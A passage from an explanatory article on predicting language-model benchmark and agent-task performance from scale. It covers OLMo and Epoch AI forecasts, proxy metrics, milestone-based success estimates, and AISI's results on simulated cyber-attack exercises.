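| ARC-Challenge | 40% | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |

The average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion one. On the first four tests, every error was about two points or less. All eight forecasts, including the poor ones, were much closer to the results than the ladder's own scores, so they beat the assumption of no change. On ARC-Challenge, the method predicted about half of the 7-billion model's 22-point gain.

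The benchmark on which Meta reported success was this study's worst failure. Bhagia and colleagues trace the miss to both steps. The loss forecast was 7% too high for the 7-billion model and 9% too high for the 13-billion one. The conversion curve also gave too low an accuracy when they fed it the true loss, so both errors lowered the predicted accuracy. Meta may have avoided the conversion error because its older Llama 2 models were further up the curve than any model in the OLMo ladder.

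Errors could also cancel. On Social IQa, the loss forecast was about 4% too high, which lowered the predicted accuracy, while the conversion curve gave accuracies that were too high. The combined forecast missed by less than two points, although the conversion alone was off by almost three for the 7-billion model. On OpenBookQA, the loss forecast was within 1.3%, but the conversion curve was 6% to 8% too low.

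Bhagia and colleagues looked for a way to predict a bad fit, and suggest measuring how much the largest ladder model's loss fluctuates across its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the conversion error for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of that correlation comes from one test, Winogrande, which had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest conversion error, at 24%. Without it, the correlation across the other nine is about 0.33. They had already left Winogrande and BoolQ out of the main results because the ladder models' accuracy on them didn't rise steadily with scale. A forecaster could apply that rule beforehand, since it relies only on the small models.

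A shorter ladder made forecasts worse. When the ladder included only the models that took the least compute, which together used 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error on MMLU grew from 1.3% to about 12%, or six percentage points. These forecasts extrapolated across a more than 1,000-fold increase in compute. Adding bigger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

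### Forecasting accuracy directly

Bhagia and colleagues also checked whether the loss on the correct answer was the best stepping stone. They tried a loss that takes the wrong options into account, the loss on ordinary web text, and a single formula that goes straight from size and data to accuracy. Averaging their published errors over the eight tests gives:

| What links scale to accuracy | Average relative error, 7B | Average relative error, 13B |
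|---|---|---|
| Loss on the correct answer | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Loss over all the options | 8.2% | 7.9% |
| Loss on web text | 3.0% | 5.4% |
| Nothing (one formula) | 6.8% | 7.1% |

The answer likelihood was only about a point better than no proxy, and ordinary web-text loss did better on average. The answer likelihood was clearly better on MMLU, with errors of 1.3% and 0.7% against 5.6% and 7.1% for the single formula. Bhagia and colleagues made it their main method because they cared most about that test. They could compare the options only after seeing the targets' scores, so a forecaster in 2024 would not have known which to pick. The single formula was also at a disadvantage because it had seven constants to fit and only 16 finished models, while the conversion curve could use all the checkpoints.

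A simpler direct formula does better. Krajewski et al. use a power law with two constants, similar to the one OpenAI fitted to GPT-4's coding scores:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$C$ is training compute and $Q$ is accuracy. On multiple-choice tests, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. For instance, a model with 40% accuracy on a four-option test gets a $Q$ of 0.2. They estimate the guessing rate by training ten tiny models that can only guess.

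They trained their own models with up to 17 billion parameters, kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted the law to runs between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. The target models used up to 6.7 times more compute than the largest of those runs. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 points on the science test SciQ to 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, the error was 1.5 points, but 13% in relative terms because the models solved so few of the problems.

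Krajewski et al. then ran the two-step method on the same models, with negative log-likelihood as the proxy. Their power law had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.7 for the two-step method with an S-shaped conversion curve and 4.4 with a straight line. They attribute the difference to compounding, since any error in the loss forecast carries over into the accuracy forecast. They add that the two-step fits often matched the training data better but still extrapolated worse. However, in their published averages, the two-step fits also matched the training data slightly worse, so a poor fit may be part of the problem.

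The two studies don't really contradict each other. One extrapolated across a factor of 80 to 200 in compute, to models with far more training text per parameter than most models in the ladder. The other extrapolated across a factor of at most 6.7 and kept the ratio of text to parameters fixed in this test. Over a short distance with a fixed training recipe, a smooth accuracy curve is enough, and a proxy adds a source of error. Neither study shows which method would predict better across a factor of 1,000.

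### Epoch AI's fits and the 80% forecast

An earlier attempt by the research institute Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), pooled 36 models from many developers, with 11 architectures and a range of five orders of magnitude in compute. It used a published scaling law to estimate each model's general loss from its size and training data, instead of measuring the loss directly. It then expressed that loss as "scaled compute", the compute an ideally balanced model would need to reach it. To test forecasts, it held out the largest models, fitted S-shaped curves of benchmark scores against scaled compute to the rest, and compared the curves' predictions with the held-out models' scores.

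For whole benchmarks, the average error was 6 percentage points at a lead of ten, and it grew with the lead. That is three times the average error in Krajewski et al. at a slightly longer lead, which is expected when mixing recipes and estimating losses. Single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors, especially tasks scored by multiple choice. Epoch AI found that it is hard to predict a steep rise from models that all score poorly.

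Epoch AI also made a forecast about models that did not yet have public scores. If trends continued, BIG-Bench performance could pass 80%, which Epoch took as human level, at about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP of scaled compute. Epoch put the chance of reaching that level by $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at about 90%. This counts as a registered forecast because Epoch published it in June 2023 with a number and a range.

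Llama 3 405B is useful for checking the forecast because its training compute is public and Meta considers its balance of size and data close to ideal. It used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's central estimate. A score slightly under 80% would fit the forecast, and one well above 80% would mean that models reached that level earlier than forecast.

A fair test of Epoch AI's forecast must use the kinds of prompts that developers used up to 2023, because its curve describes scores under those prompts. Adding written-out reasoning to the prompt raised PaLM from chance to nearly perfect accuracy on Web of Lies, and a similar gain across the benchmark could put a model above 80% long before the curve reaches that score. Without a comparison under the earlier prompts, the forecast remains untested.

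### Proxies taken from worked solutions

Answer likelihood on a multiple-choice test depends on a few words. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) instead use a long worked solution written by a person or a strong model. The model under test reads the solution and, at every token, gives its probabilities for the next one. The researchers compute ten measures from these probabilities, including how the model ranked the solution's actual next token, whether that token was among its top few choices, and how spread out its probabilities were. Combining these measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 proxies, all computed from one reading without sampling answers.

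They tested these on OLMo-3-7B, another open model from the Allen Institute, for which many training checkpoints are public. They fitted curves to checkpoints up to step 80,000 and forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. To choose a proxy for each test, they fitted all 80 to the early half of the window and kept the one that best predicted the rest of it, so the choice did not depend on the target. They compared it with the loss on web text and with compute alone. The errors, in percentage points, were:

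| Test | Chosen proxy | Web-text loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | **0.3** | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | **0.1** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | **0.4** | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| Winogrande | **1.0** | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | **2.2** | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | **1.1** | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | **2.5** | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | **3.4** |
| ARC-Easy | 4.9 | **0.1** | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | **0.0** |
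| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The method looks best on HellaSwag. All three fits matched the early checkpoints well, but the loss curve overshot the final accuracy by more than nine points, while the proxy came within a third of a point. On average the proxy halved the error. But it was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, and it wasn't "comparable" on all the others, as Patel and colleagues claim. It missed by 4.9 points on ARC-Easy, where the loss-based prediction was almost exact, and by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the compute-based prediction was almost exact. Each error comes from a single final checkpoint, so some of the near-exact predictions are probably luck.

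The lead of 18 also needs qualification because the study appears to have used the final model's own proxy value, much as the likelihood law for Pythia did. It describes fitting a curve from each predictor to accuracy and evaluating it at the final checkpoint. A developer at step 80,000 would know the final compute but would have to forecast the final proxy. Patel and colleagues tested such proxy forecasts separately on six harder reasoning benchmarks, extrapolating to about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. They did not forecast accuracy on those benchmarks. All the checkpoints come from one training run, so the study doesn't show that the curves would carry over from a small model to a large one.

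### Probability on the wrong options

The loss on correct answers usually improves smoothly with scale, but accuracy, which depends on it, is harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in how evaluators compute multiple-choice scores. Using checkpoints from five model families and 12 well-known benchmarks, they measured how closely the models' scores on each question followed training compute.

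On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the correct option's probability by the total for all the listed options, as evaluators do next, reduced that figure to 40%. Converting the normalized probability into a right-or-wrong score lowered the correlations again. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used in 2023 to smooth out jumps, restored none of the lost correlation.

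A forecast of the correct answer's likelihood isn't enough to predict multiple-choice accuracy, which also depends on how much probability models put on each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 40%. If the remaining 60% is split evenly between the wrong options, the model answers correctly, but if it all goes to one of them, the model gets the question wrong. As compute increased, the probabilities on right and wrong options tended to rise together, but for a given probability on the right answer, the amount on wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. According to the paper, averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation, because accuracy depends on which option has the highest probability.

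Right-or-wrong scoring alone causes part of the final drop in correlation. Suppose every model above some level of compute answers a question correctly and every model below it fails. No right-or-wrong score could follow compute more regularly, yet its rank correlation with compute is only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of models that succeed. If the top fifth succeed, the correlation is 0.69, below the cutoff of 0.75. Scoring can't explain the larger fall, from 90% to 40%, because it happens before any answers are scored.

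Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave this to future work. The OLMo 2 results suggest this would be hard. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the correct answer's loss with one that covers every option, errors in the MMLU forecast rose to 18% and 20%. The new loss was closer to what decides accuracy, but it fit the usual scaling formula less well, and small errors in forecasting it led to large errors in accuracy. Their original forecast came within a point on MMLU without any information about wrong options, so fluctuations on individual questions don't always ruin a forecast of the overall score.

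### Where forecasts break down

Reliability also varies between tasks. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Bhagia and colleagues had good forecasts on a similar proportion, four tests out of eight after removing two unsuitable ones. Better metrics reduce the problem but, according to Lourie and colleagues, don't remove it.

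Their own experiments show that small models can mislead forecasters when they are poorly tuned. They trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The accuracy of the prediction depended on how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations there was no visible scaling law, with 64 there was a rough one, and with 256 there was an accurate one. Small models are much more sensitive to these settings. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes every size with the same modest effort, the small models will look worse than they should, so the trend will look too steep and the forecast for the large model will be too optimistic.

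Meta saw a related effect in Llama 3. Adding GSM8K's practice problems at the end of training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark by 24%, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible. A forecaster who extrapolated from the small model would have greatly overestimated the large model's gain.

Better tuning would improve only the loss forecast. To test the conversion from loss to accuracy separately, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, put the true later loss on web text into the usual S-shaped curve. They fitted one curve per task to 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, then predicted accuracy on 66 tasks in other runs. The average error was still 3.6 points. It was also 3.6 on MMLU, barely better than the 3.9 from always predicting the average accuracy of the earlier runs. For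 model families that weren't in the fit, including Pythia, the error was about four times as large as for new runs of the same recipe.

A network trained by the New York University group to forecast accuracy did better, with an average error of 2.0 points. Its inputs are the accuracies from the first fifth of a run and the model's probability for each token of a text sample, instead of only the average loss. Its lead is therefore at most a factor of five. Its 80% prediction intervals contained 77.6% of results, and few of the other studies check how reliable their uncertainty estimates are. The test used web-text loss, so it doesn't show how well the conversion works with answer likelihood, but it does show that average loss leaves out information about what a model can do.

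### Starting above chance

Most of these forecasts began with models that had already made some progress, as Epoch AI said was necessary. Krajewski et al. fitted their power law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. On a four-option test, that excludes every model below 30%. They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only past some level of compute, which differs from task to task. When they trained models on web text alone, performance on code and math stayed close to chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. The power law can predict how much an ability will improve after it has appeared, but not the compute at which it will appear.

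A common way to run a multiple-choice test is to print the options and see which letter the model prefers. Bhagia and colleagues note that models can't do this until they have several billion parameters, so all 16 ladder models would have been too small. They avoided the problem by comparing the likelihoods of the full answer texts, a format on which even small models improve. Their main forecasts therefore don't cover answering by letter, which was a threshold ability for these models and the kind of jump a forecaster would most want to predict. They list chance-level scores on the ladder as one of three reasons why predictions fail.

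One result in Patel and colleagues' study does concern models too weak to show measurable ability on the target score. They tried to predict which of 25 training corpora would produce the best 1-billion-parameter model, judged by ten multiple-choice tests. They trained small models, some with only 4 million parameters, on each corpus and ranked the corpora by proxies computed on worked solutions. At about one hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute, the best proxy ordered more than 85% of pairs of corpora correctly. Ranking by the small models' test accuracy needed more than a tenth of the large model's compute to do as well, because accuracy was mostly noise at smaller sizes.

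They report this result for the best of their 80 proxies, which they chose already knowing the correct ranking, so a developer who had to choose a proxy in advance might do worse. A ranking also shows only which corpus to use, not the model size at which accuracy will rise above chance.

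## Agent tasks: steps completed as a forecast of whole tasks completed

Language models also work as agents. A program prompts the model repeatedly, runs the commands it writes and shows it the results until the job is done or the budget runs out. One mistake in a long job can ruin the whole attempt, so success rates can stay at zero through many model releases. Estimating a very low success rate by resampling is rarely affordable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. One full-length attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At that price, the 10,000 attempts that PassUntil allowed for a single coding problem would cost about $850,000. Evaluators therefore give partial credit for steps completed, much as the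 re-scoring of GPT-3's arithmetic gave credit for correct digits.

### Multiplying milestones

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues, 2024) introduced two ways to estimate an agent's success rate on a job it never finishes. The simpler one splits the job into milestones, which the agent must pass in a fixed order. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already done everything before it, and measure how often it gets to the next. If $M_i$ means that the agent has passed milestone $i$ of $n$, the estimate for the whole job is

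$$P(\text{job}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

Suppose a job has two milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it finishes the job 1% of the time. With 100 attempts at the whole job, the standard error of the measured completion rate is about 1 percentage point, as large as the rate itself. With 100 attempts at each milestone, multiplying the two pass rates gives an estimate of the completion rate with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Both tests take about the same amount of work, because each milestone is only part of the job.

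The gain in precision is larger when the agent never passes a milestone. One of DeepMind's tasks had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unassisted attempts at every one. Phuong and colleagues assumed beforehand that every success rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely and that the four rates were independent. They then calculated an upper limit on the success rate for the whole task, with a 97.5% probability that the true rate was lower. The limit was under 1 in 2,700, whereas forty failures at the whole task would have given about 9% by the same calculation. Most of the extra precision comes from assuming that the agent must pass all four milestones.

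*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that a limit of this kind depends on the assumed starting probabilities and doesn't guarantee how often the procedure will be wrong. It also warns that a prepared starting point may not resemble the state an agent would reach by itself. Phuong and colleagues made no claim about repeated attempts. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 2,700, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be 31%.

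### Counting an expert's help in bits

For jobs on which the agent couldn't get through the milestones, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed. Each time the program prompts the model, it draws $N$ possible next actions and sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. A human expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action at position $i$ counts as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help, and the estimated success rate is one half raised to the total number of bits. If the expert's choices are $i_1, \dots, i_k$, that equals

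$$P(\text{job}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

An expert who picks the first action twice and then the third gives $1 + 1 + 3.6$ bits, which implies an estimated success rate of 1 in 48.

The weights $\tfrac12, \tfrac16, \tfrac1{12}, \dots$ add up to 1, so they can serve as guessed probabilities for the useful action's position in the list. Even the first action has a weight of only $\tfrac12$, a penalty of one bit, so an agent that needs no help through 20 prompts gets an estimate of $(\tfrac12)^{20}$, or about one in a million.

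### Checking the estimates against real success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that agents can sometimes finish, so that they could measure the true success rate. The tasks involve files, short programs, and logic and mathematics questions. The researchers chose tasks whose steps depend heavily on one another, which favors the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six tasks and GPT-3.5 attempted four, so the results describe older models. Each agent made 100 attempts at the whole task and 100 at each milestone. Højmark and colleagues started later milestones from the agent's own successful attempts at the previous one, whereas DeepMind had started them from a human-written solution.

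The whole-job attempts were graded in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, as the method assumes. Outcome grading counted only the final answer, which is usually what matters to a user or a victim.

| Job | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate | Strict result | Outcome result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1% | 3% |
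| Debugging | 2 | 36% | 5.0% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 18% | 0.0% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 67% | 13.8% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 32% | 1.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39% | 0.4% | 46% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 77% | 5.5% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 25% | 1.7% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 56% | 0.2% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 8 | 95% | 0.4% | 96% | 96% |
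| Average | | 44% | 3% | 46% | 58% |

The milestone estimates did well against strict grading, with only one true rate falling outside its estimate's 97.5% interval. They were too low on all ten jobs against outcome grading, by 14 points on average, and seven true rates fell outside the interval. The error therefore comes from assuming one fixed route, not from the multiplication. On the scavenger hunt, 33 of the 79 attempts that reached the right answer had missed a milestone or passed one out of order. Agents can do some steps in a different sequence, or reach the answer in a way the milestone writer didn't think of. Højmark and colleagues expect the bias to grow as jobs become more complex, since a written list will cover a smaller share of the possible routes.

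For most of the jobs, the estimate was within a factor of two of the measured success rate. The exception was the agent script job, where the estimate was 30 times too low. This was the only one of the ten jobs with a success rate below 10%, the range that evaluators of dangerous abilities care about most. But its measured rate comes from three successes in 100 attempts, and one job can't show how the method behaves on rare successes in general.

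The expert estimates were much worse and showed little relation to the true rates. On repeated doubling, the estimate was 0.4% for an agent that succeeded 96% of the time. That estimate is $(\tfrac12)^8$, with one factor of $\tfrac12$ for each of the eight milestones. Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula could convert bits into success rates, because adding trivial steps to an easy job can raise its bit count to that of a hard job the agent rarely finishes, without making the easy job any harder.

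Both methods estimate the success rate of an existing model. To forecast a later model, an evaluator would have to extrapolate the milestone rates. A constant bias would have a limited effect on the forecast, because it would shift the whole curve without changing its direction. But in these ten jobs, the gap between estimate and outcome ranged from 1 to 40 points, so there is little reason to expect it to stay constant as models improve.

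### The 32-step network exercise

In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a network of about 20 computers, agents have to work through 32 steps from the beginning. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports the average number of steps that agents complete, and these partial scores form a series that ends with agents completing the whole attack.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions, in 3 of 10 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported 6 of 10 for a later checkpoint of the same model and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, added two Chinese models whose weights were public or soon would be, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment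 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). All the averages below are for a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is inferred from GLM-5.2's. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, and AISI and CAISI put GLM-5.2's average at step 11.

| Model | Release | Average steps | Full completions | Expected if every step were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 11 | none | 8% |
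| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none reported | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Most capable US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 | about 80% |

AISI published no forecast of when a model would first finish the exercise, so any extrapolation has to be reconstructed with the outcome already known. The last column and the two forecasts that follow are reconstructions of this kind, not AISI's findings.

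A forecaster who extended the average number of steps in a straight line, and expected the first full completion when it reached 32, would have been more than seven months late. The average rose by about five steps in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A line through those two points gives 19 steps for April 2026, when the actual average was 22, and doesn't reach 32 until about the end of November. The mistake is to equate the first completion with an average of 32, because the average reaches 32 only when every attempt succeeds, and the first success comes long before that.

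The other method converts the average into a completion rate. If an agent passes each step with the same probability $q$ and stops at its first failure, it completes $q + q^2 + \dots + q^{32}$ steps on average and finishes the exercise with probability $q^{32}$. Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies a $q$ of 95.3% and a completion rate of 22%. In February, this method would have forecast that full completions were achievable, two months before anyone saw one. Its forecasts were also too high for every model in the table, but ten straight failures by Opus 4.6 would happen about 9% of the time at a true rate of 22%, so they couldn't have ruled out that rate.

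A forecaster in February could therefore have read the same two averages as "already possible" or as "not until the end of the year". The true date fell between the two, much closer to the earlier one. The straight-line forecast is also imprecise, because AISI ran only five attempts by Opus 4.5 up to the full budget. If attempts by one model typically varied by six steps (an invented figure, since AISI shows the spread only in plots), then one standard error either way would put the date when the line reaches 32 steps anywhere from August 2026 to the middle of 2028.

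The equal-difficulty forecasts were probably too high because some steps are much harder than others, and many attempts stop at the hard ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The averages for Mythos Preview also fit this explanation. Its three completed attempts account for 96 of its 220 steps, so its seven failures averaged about 18 steps, only two more than the Opus 4.6 average. Most of the rise in the average from 16 to 22 therefore came from the completed attempts. The early warning was the previous rise from 11 to 16, when no model had finished the task.

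Step counts also can't show how an agent would do on the steps after the one where it gets stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed a second AISI exercise, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part. AISI notes that the failure is weak evidence about the model's ability with industrial systems. Starting agents at later milestones, as DeepMind did, would have helped a forecaster tell whether one hard step was followed by easy ones or by more hard ones. If the later steps were easy, a small improvement could take a model from the middle of the exercise to the end.

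A model can also earn partial credit without completing any tasks. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 security tasks that award credit by stages, UK AISI and CAISI measured scores of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not reach the final stage on any task, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

### Release dates instead of compute

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the training compute of the models in this series, so outsiders have to measure a forecast's lead in calendar time rather than as a ratio of compute. Opus 4.6 came out about two months before Mythos Preview, but outsiders can't tell whether their training compute differed by a factor of two or ten.

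Forecasting by date works only if the forecaster follows the best model at each date. GLM-5.2, for example, came out seven months after Opus 4.5 and did no better. The trend also depends on how fast a few companies release models, which they can change at any time.

Even published compute figures would leave much unexplained. The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. If both had the same true rate, a gain at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. But the later checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, so the improvement is probably real. AISI concludes that a new version of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what the best systems can do. The studies on Pythia and OLMo kept the training recipe fixed so that mainly scale varied.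 Between commercial models, the data, the post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) and the amount of practice on agent tasks can all change, so a jump in steps can't be attributed to any one of them.

The program around the model also changes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* compared older and newer models on long attempts, using agents with a tool that condensed their history so they could keep working within a limited memory. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from such tools and how much from the models, though newer models made better use of large budgets even with the same type of tools.

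A token budget that is too small can hide a model's ability to complete a task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a 10-million-token limit would have produced zero completions for every model, including Mythos Preview. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take human experts longer, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

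Giving every model the same token budget doesn't make the comparison neutral either, because older models often stop improving early, whereas recent ones can use 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluations usually allow. AISI measured this effect on its narrower cyber tasks using the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human expert time) that a model completes 80% of the time. Among models released over the past year, the trend in the best models' time horizon was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. For example, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double every 2.9 months if its trend were 60% steeper. At the current frontier, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

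Even at the smaller budget, progress outpaced AISI's published trends. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law, so this isn't a failed registered forecast, but either curve would have been too slow if used as one. Average gains also don't hold for every task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, and a single exercise could easily be one of them.

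AISI did predict the outcome of its next exercise, Zero Energy, a better-defended network that took five months to build. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every attempt they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The institute had not planted a route into this network, so the agents had to find their own, and evaluators had no obvious list of steps to count in advance.
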